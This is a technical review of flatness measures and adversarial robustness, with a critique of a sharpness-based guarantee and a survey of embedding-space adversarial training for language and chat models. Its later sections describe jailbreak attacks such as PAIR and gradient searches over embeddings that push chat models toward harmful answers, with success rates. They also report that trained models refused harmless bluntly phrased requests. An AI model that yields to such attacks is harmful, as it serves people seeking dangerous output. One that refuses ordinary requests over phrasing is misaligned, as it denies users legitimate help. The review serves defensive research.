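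Relative sharpness was also a poor way to compare the robustness of an ordinary ResNet and an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's loss stayed low over a distance about 20 times as long, but the trace of its Hessian was around 1.0, compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. By this measure, the more robust network was slightly sharper. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

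Unusual flatness might at least help detect attacks. A simple threshold on relative sharpness distinguished clean CIFAR-10 images from attacked ones with 92% accuracy. The paper describes this result as preliminary and does not test the threshold against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could stop soon after the label flips, before reaching the flat region, or look for an adversarial example with an ordinary value of κ.

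### The missing gradient term

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, Vicente Opazo objects to the fourth step of the proof. Training minimises the average loss, so at a minimum the average gradient is zero. The gradients for individual images can still be large if they cancel out, but the guarantee is supposed to hold for each image separately.

Opazo's counterexample has two labels and three training points, all with the same single feature, x = 1. Two of the points have label 1 and the third has label 0. A model has to make the same prediction for all three, so the lowest average loss comes from giving label 1 a probability of 2/3. Weights of 0 for label 0 and log 2 (about 0.693) for label 1 do this. At each point, the derivative of the loss with respect to label 1's weight is the predicted probability of label 1 minus the point's label. That is −1/3 for each of the two points with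 label 1 and 2/3 for the other. The three derivatives add up to zero, but none of them is zero.

Suppose an attacker lowers x from 1 to 0.99 at one of the points with label 1. The loss rises from log(1 + 2⁻¹) to log(1 + 2⁻⁰·⁹⁹), an increase of 2.32 × 10⁻³. Relative sharpness is 0.480 × 0.444 × 1 = 0.214, and the published bound allows an increase of only 1.10 × 10⁻⁵. The true increase is more than 210 times as large. For a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the bound gives a safe distance of 0.0299, yet this change of 0.01 raises the loss by about 23 times the tolerance.

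The proof also fails in the more usual case, where no labels contradict each other and the network fits every training image. The gradient on each image is then small, but the network's confidence shrinks the curvature term too. With two labels, both the gradient and κ are roughly proportional to the probability of the wrong label when that probability is small. The gradient term is also proportional to Δ, and the curvature term to Δ², so the gradient term is larger for any small enough change. It would disappear only if the gradient for that image were exactly zero, which cannot happen with finite weights and nonzero features.

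Opazo also tested five ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 test images, giving 10,240 network-image pairs. He moved each image's features in the direction of the loss gradient and compared the rise in loss with the curvature term. For changes of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in every pair. At 0.1%, the omitted gradient term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. He then used curvature alone to calculate how far the features could move before the loss rose by more than 0.10. For 24.43% of the pairs, a change within that distance raised the loss by more than 0.10.

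This last figure is not the failure rate of the published guarantee, because Opazo's test left out the cubic term, which could be large for a real network and would shorten the safe distance. He also changed the features directly, and an attacker who can only change pixels may not be able to produce the same features. The test does show that the omitted gradient term is far from negligible in trained networks.

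### A bound that holds

Opazo's repair puts the gradient term back and replaces κ. If d is the change to the features, then

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖·‖g‖ + (D²/8)·‖d‖²

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features and D is the largest distance between the weight rows of any two labels. For the three-point example, this gives 2.317 × 10⁻³, just above the true increase of 2.316 × 10⁻³. The safe distance for a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ becomes 0.00043, about 70 times shorter than before. For changes to the input, one divides the safe distance in feature space by C, so the guarantee still needs a limit on how fast the features can change.

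In the CIFAR-10 test, the new bound held in all 71,680 measurements. It was very close to the true increase for the smallest changes, but typically 38 times the true increase for changes of 1% of the features' length.

The second term of the new bound uses the highest curvature that any mixture of probabilities could produce, and relative sharpness does not appear in the bound. The bound uses this maximum because an attacker can move the features to where the model is uncertain, which a low κ at the original picture does not rule out.

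Replacing κ also solves a problem that Opazo does not discuss. The weight change in the proof has size Δ‖w‖, so the cubic term should grow with ‖w‖³. But the cubic term in the October 2025 preprint of Walter and colleagues' paper does not depend on the size of the weights, and the bound that Opazo quotes from the conference version has the same term.

For example, suppose a model's two features are the input itself, (0.72, 0.68), and its weights are (500, 0) for the correct label and (0, 500) for the other. The correct label scores 20 higher, so the model is almost certain, and both the gradient and κ are tiny. Moving the input to (0.68, 0.72), a distance of 0.057, makes the wrong label score 20 higher and raises the loss from almost zero to 20. The original bound limits the rise to less than 0.0001, even with the gradient term restored. The repaired bound limits it to 200, which is loose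 but correct.

### Equivalent weights with different scores

Relative sharpness can also change while the classifier stays the same. It is designed to be unaffected when all the features are rescaled together, but according to a footnote in the 2024 paper, the simplified version can change when they are rescaled one at a time. Take two features, each equal to 1, and suppose the squared weights on each feature add up to 1. Then ‖w‖²‖φ‖² is 2 × 2 = 4. Multiplying the first feature by 10 and dividing its weights by 10 leaves every score the same, but the product becomes 1.01 × 101, or about 102.

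Opazo examines a different change, which adds the same numbers to every label's row of weights. This shifts all the scores for an input by the same amount, so the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between scores, stay the same. In the three-point example, the weights (0, 0.693), (−0.347, 0.347) and (10, 10.693) define the same classifier, but their relative sharpness is 0.214, 0.107 and 95.3 respectively. Adding large enough numbers can make the relative sharpness as high as one likes.

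Subtracting the average row from every row gives the lowest value, 0.107 here, and removes this ambiguity. Opazo calls the result the quotient proxy. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets, the ordinary value started only 10 to 12% above the centred one, and weight decay brought the two closer during training. Some software and textbooks instead fix one label's weights at zero, which is an equally valid way to write the same classifier but roughly doubled relative sharpness in Opazo's tests.

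The ambiguity does not by itself make a guarantee false, because a bound could hold for every way of writing the weights and give a shorter safe distance for some of them. It is more of a problem for anyone who uses the measure as a training penalty. Opazo took 45 pairs of models with identical predictions but different weights, where one model's relative sharpness was 100 times the other's. After one training step with the measure in the objective, the two models' predictions differed in every pair. With the centred measure, they still matched to within rounding error.

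Centring does not remove the effect of confidence, because the middle factor remains, so a confidently wrong prediction looks just as flat as before.

### Which parts of the claim survive

Flatness does not imply the local guarantee as Walter and colleagues stated it. The loss can still be guaranteed to stay within a tolerance near a given picture, but the distance over which this holds depends on the gradient at that picture, the differences between the labels' weights and how fast the features can change. High confidence helps by making the gradient small. Even with a gradient of zero, the safe distance in feature space for a tolerance t is only 2√(2t)/D, which shrinks as the weights grow. Enlarging the weights to increase a model's confidence therefore reduces this zero-gradient distance, and κ does not reflect the reduction.

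Measurements at the picture alone cannot guarantee robustness. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proves that a classifier can have an arbitrarily large margin and a very small loss at one point while its output changes arbitrarily sharply nearby. The constant C excludes such cases in both bounds, but it describes the input space, not the flatness of the weights.

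The negative half of the claim has much stronger support. The attack paths show that a flat loss does not mean that a prediction is right. They do not depend on the proof, they look alike across four kinds of network, and the formula for κ predicts them. Walter and colleagues conclude that a useful measure would have to separate the stability of the features from the confidence of the last layer. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) proposes a measure for convolutional networks but leaves this separation to future work.

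Research on ordinary test accuracy has reached a similar result. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, trained small transformers on modular addition, where a model can memorise its training examples long before it learns the general rule. SAM alone made the weights much flatter, but the models went on memorising. Weight decay led them to learn the rule, and adding SAM to weight decay cut the number of epochs needed to as little as a quarter. Flat weights therefore helped only when combined with something else that favoured the general rule. The study did not test adversarial attacks, so it suggests only by analogy that flat weights do not guarantee robustness.

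Walter and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Opazo or a correction by early October 2026.

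## Language models, where inputs are words

Nearly all the tests so far were attacks on images, whose colour values can change by small amounts such as 1/255. An attacker can replace a word but cannot shift it slightly, so most adversarial training and smoothness penalties for language models act on embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model. Flatness in this section means input-space flatness, or how little the loss changes when the embeddings change, except in the case of SAM, which makes the loss flat in weight space.

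### Small changes to word vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up an embedding for each one. Embeddings are continuous, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them, and PGD can change them just as it changes pixels.

However, a small change to an embedding may not correspond to any real text. Suppose the embedding of "good" is (1.0, 0.2) and the nearest word is "great" at (0.9, 0.5), a distance of 0.32. Adversarial training that allows changes of up to 0.1 covers points around "good" that match no word, but does not cover the swap to "great", which a real attacker could make.

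*FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) calls an attacker who changes embeddings "strictly stronger" than one who changes text, because embeddings can change in ways that text cannot. This is true only if the attacker can move a word's embedding far enough to match a replacement word's. Even then, changing existing embeddings does not cover attacks that add words.

Zhu and colleagues accepted this mismatch because they wanted the benefits of adversarial training, not usable attacks. Adversarial texts are also hard to generate automatically, because replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, and checking for this can require a human reader. A photograph, by contrast, keeps its correct label when every colour value changes by 4/255.

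The model learns its embeddings along with its other weights, so the rescaling that distorts weight-space flatness also affects the budget. Doubling all the embeddings and halving the weights applied to them makes a fixed budget half as large relative to the distances between words.

### FreeLB, SMART and R3F

Three methods from 2019 and 2020 applied these ideas to fine-tuning, in which a model already trained on large amounts of text learns a specific task. Their main aim was higher accuracy on ordinary text.

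FreeLB is adversarial training on embeddings. Each step of its attack computes the gradient with respect to the embeddings, and the same backward pass gives the gradient with respect to the weights with almost no extra computation. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all the steps and then updates the weights once, so the model learns from several versions of each sentence. Standard PGD training uses only the weight gradient from the final attacked input.

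Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, kept the ordinary loss and added a penalty on the largest change in the model's output near the input:

L(x) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ KL( f(x), f(x + δ) ) + KL( f(x + δ), f(x) ) ]

Here x stands for the embeddings of a sentence. SMART's penalty resembles that of TRADES but measures the divergence in both directions. In the earlier TRADES example, the second direction would add 0.31 to the 0.23. SMART used a budget of 0.00001 per embedding value and a one-step search. It also limits how much each weight update can change the model's outputs.

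*Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2020) introduced R3F, which uses the same penalty but with random noise instead of a search for the worst change δ.

The table shows results for RoBERTa-large, a language model with 356 million parameters, on four tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. The model must judge whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, whether two questions mean the same in QQP, whether a film review is positive in SST-2, and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA. The CoLA score is a correlation multiplied by 100. The last column gives Aghajanyan and colleagues' estimate of the computation per update, counting a forward pass as 1 and a backward pass as 2, where S is the number of search steps.

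| Fine-tuning | MNLI | QQP | SST-2 | CoLA | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2% | 92.2% | 96.4% | 68.0 | 3 |
| FreeLB | 90.6% | 92.6% | 96.7% | 71.1 | 3 + 3S |
| SMART | 91.1% | 92.4% | 96.9% | 70.6 | 3 + 3S |
| R3F | 91.1% | 92.4% | 97.0% | 71.2 | 4 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SMART with one search step takes twice as much computation, and R3F takes a third more. The estimate for FreeLB seems slightly too high, because FreeLB as Zhu and colleagues describe it needs only S forward and backward passes for S steps.

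All three methods improved on ordinary fine-tuning, whereas adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy on images. The differences between the three are too small to rank them, especially since the R3F figures are the best of ten runs and the FreeLB figures are medians of five. R3F's results suggest that clean accuracy does not depend on finding the worst input change.

Some of SMART's gain also came from limiting the weight updates. On RTE, a small GLUE task similar to MNLI, SMART raised the accuracy of the smaller BERT-base model from 63.5% to 71.2%. Without the smoothness penalty, accuracy was still 70.8%. The penalty mattered more on MNLI, where it accounted for 0.8 points of a 1.1-point gain.

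### What these methods show about robustness

Zhu and colleagues measured robustness only in embedding space, using PGD with 2,000 steps to find the largest rise in loss near each sentence. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, FreeLB reduced the median rise by 41% on RTE, 77% on CoLA and 65% on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. These results show that FreeLB made the loss flatter around the inputs, but not how often an attack would succeed, because the researchers used only sentences that every model classified correctly and kept the changes small enough that a reference model made no errors.

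Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. Its accuracy was 56.9%, compared with a published 51.9% for RoBERTa-large with ordinary fine-tuning. Both models had trained on other ANLI examples, and no one searched for inputs that would fool SMART in particular. SMART was more accurate on these difficult sentences, but the result is weak evidence of how accurate it would be under a new attack.

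A competition entry, *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), also compared FreeLB with a KL-divergence penalty. Its smaller model scored 57.53 on a logical reasoning task with either method. The entry used the penalty for its larger model because it took less computation than FreeLB. This comparison also measured task scores rather than robustness to attack.

### Word-swap attacks on a small classifier

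Zhang and colleagues tested SAM against attacks on real text. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to classify film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset as positive or negative, then used two attacks that search for word replacements to change the model's prediction. PSO uses particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate texts move towards the best ones found so far. IGA uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters successful candidates.

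For adversarial training, Zhang and colleagues added texts produced by one of three attacks to the training data. Unlike FreeLB, this method does not change any embeddings. The third attack, Textfooler, also replaces words. Lower attack success rates in the table mean a more robust model.

| Training | Clean accuracy | PSO success | IGA success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 22.7% | 84.1% |
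| SAM | 84.6% | 17.1% | 74.5% |
| Adversarial, IGA texts | 84.0% | 22.1% | 71.7% |
| Adversarial, PSO texts | 83.8% | 16.9% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial, Textfooler texts | 83.6% | 21.1% | 72.9% |

SAM lowered the success rates of both attacks without reducing clean accuracy. Adversarial training on one attack worked slightly better than SAM against that attack, but helped little or not at all against the other. SAM's protection was more even, which is useful when a developer does not know which attack to expect.

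Adversarial training lowers the average success rates of PSO and IGA attacks by 2.7 and 7.0 points compared with standard training, so Zhang and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it hurts overall robustness. The increases they report, 2.9 points for PSO and 2.6 points for IGA, are relative to SAM.

The test is also too small to rank the methods. The standard Rotten Tomatoes test set has 1,066 reviews, and these models classify about 900 of them correctly. If the attacks ran on all 900, SAM's 5.6-point advantage over standard training under PSO would probably not be due to chance, but its 0.2-point deficit against adversarial training would be about two reviews. If the attacks ran on a sample of 200, even the 5.6-point gap could easily be due to chance.

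None of the models was robust to IGA. SAM kept about 22% accuracy under this attack and the best adversarially trained model about 24%, assuming that the success rates count only reviews the model first classified correctly, as is usual. These results justify testing SAM on more text models, but results from one small classifier and one dataset cannot show that flat weights can replace adversarial training for language.

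### Chat models trained on embedding attacks

An attacker usually wants a chat model to give a harmful answer that it would normally refuse. These attacks, called jailbreaks, may add text to a request or reword it. R2D2, an adversarial training method by Mazeika and colleagues, generates such added text during training, which takes a lot of computation because the search must try many token combinations.

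Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, attacked the embeddings instead. Their method, CAT, minimises the sum of three terms:

−log p(safe answer | x + δ) + log p(harmful answer | x + δ) − log p(useful answer | ordinary request)

In this loss, x is a harmful request, and δ changes the embedding of each of its tokens. The attack uses ten gradient steps to search for the δ that makes the harmful answer most likely. The first two terms train the model towards refusing under that attack, and the third keeps it useful for ordinary requests. The budget for each token was between 5% and 10% of the average embedding size, which avoids the scaling problem of a fixed budget.

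A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary requests in its training data. It trains the model to increase its preference for the safe answer by a fixed amount over the original model's, which discourages it from drifting too far from the original.

CAT and CAPO used far less computation than R2D2. R2D2 needs 2,570 forward and backward passes to build one attack, while CAT and CAPO need 20. Over all of training, R2D2 used 299 times as many passes as CAPO and about 700 times as many as CAT.

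#### Robustness gained

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and tested them with attacks on real text. CAT considerably increased each model's average robustness, but Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B remained vulnerable to PAIR, an attack in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request. PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against a Zephyr model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against one trained with CAT. None of the three main attacks succeeded against Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO.

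These figures come from only 40 harmful requests, so 40% and 10% are 16 and 4 successes. Even with no successes in 40 attempts, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

To check that the robustness came from the embedding attacks, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned the Gemma model with CAPO but without the attack δ. The model became no more robust, so training it to prefer safe answers on unaltered requests was not enough, at least for this model. Using one attack step instead of ten gave about the same robustness but left the model slightly less useful.

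They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under an attack that adds text. If this correlation holds more widely, embedding attacks would be a good substitute for slower tests. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is consistent with a correlation across only four models, all versions of Gemma, so the evidence is weak.

#### Usefulness lost

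All the models trained with CAT did somewhat worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among seven Gemma models trained with CAPO at different settings, those with larger budgets were generally more robust but less useful. At one extreme, the model was highly robust but no longer useful.

Standard tests can miss part of this loss because many leave out the formatting that marks a user's message in a conversation, and a model may refuse far more often when that formatting is present. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the same commanding style as the harmful training requests. The R2D2 model often refused them, while models trained with CAT and CAPO refused far fewer.

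The R2D2 model refused requests phrased as blunt commands but answered the same requests when they were phrased politely, whether or not they were harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues saw this pattern in their own models too. The models had partly learned to recognise the phrasing of the training set, so the measured robustness may not extend to requests phrased differently.

### Later versions of embedding-space training

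Embedding attacks are now a common way to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training of language models. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes versions that also change the vectors in the model's intermediate layers. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), the 2025 method MixAT adds some attacks on real text and takes about as long as CAT. The same paper cites 2025 work by Fu and colleagues, who found that training on short added texts can also protect against much longer ones.

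Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tried to explain why training with embedding attacks helps against attacks on text. They analysed a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, and proved an upper limit on its error under attack that falls as the embedding budget used in training grows. This supports the use of embedding attacks, but a smaller upper limit does not guarantee a smaller error, and a chat model is far more complicated than the model they analysed.

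The limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. If it stretches one direction tenfold, an input change of 0.1 in that direction moves the embedding by 1, so an embedding budget of 1 covers input changes of only up to 0.1 in that direction. In Fu and Wang's analysis, it is better for the singular values to be neither very large nor very small.

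They therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT. In tests on six language models and six jailbreak attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than with CAT alone. The penalty limits uneven sensitivity to the input, so the method combines adversarial training with a form of smoothness regularisation. The comparison shows what the penalty adds to adversarial training, but not how well the penalty would work on its own.

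### No direct test of flatness on chat models

A limited search in October 2026 found no study that compares a smoothness or flatness penalty with adversarial training on a current chat model under attack. The closest studies have different aims:

- *Flat-RLVR* (2026) uses SAM while training language models on problems whose answers a program can check. Its aim is better reasoning.
- *Beyond Magic Words* (2025) measures how much performance changes across prompts with similar meanings. It uses this form of flatness to choose a prompt, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.
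- *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) cites a 2025 paper on using SAM to keep a model from relearning information that developers had removed. An attacker who retrains a model changes its weights, so weight-space flatness fits that threat more directly than it fits jailbreaks.

A penalty like SMART's could plausibly help a chat model. If the model already refuses a harmful request, keeping its output stable near that request would preserve the refusal, and the penalty would not need examples of harmful answers. But it would still need either a search for the worst embedding change or random noise. R3F's success with noise was only in ordinary accuracy. A reworded request may lie far outside the region where the penalty keeps the output stable.
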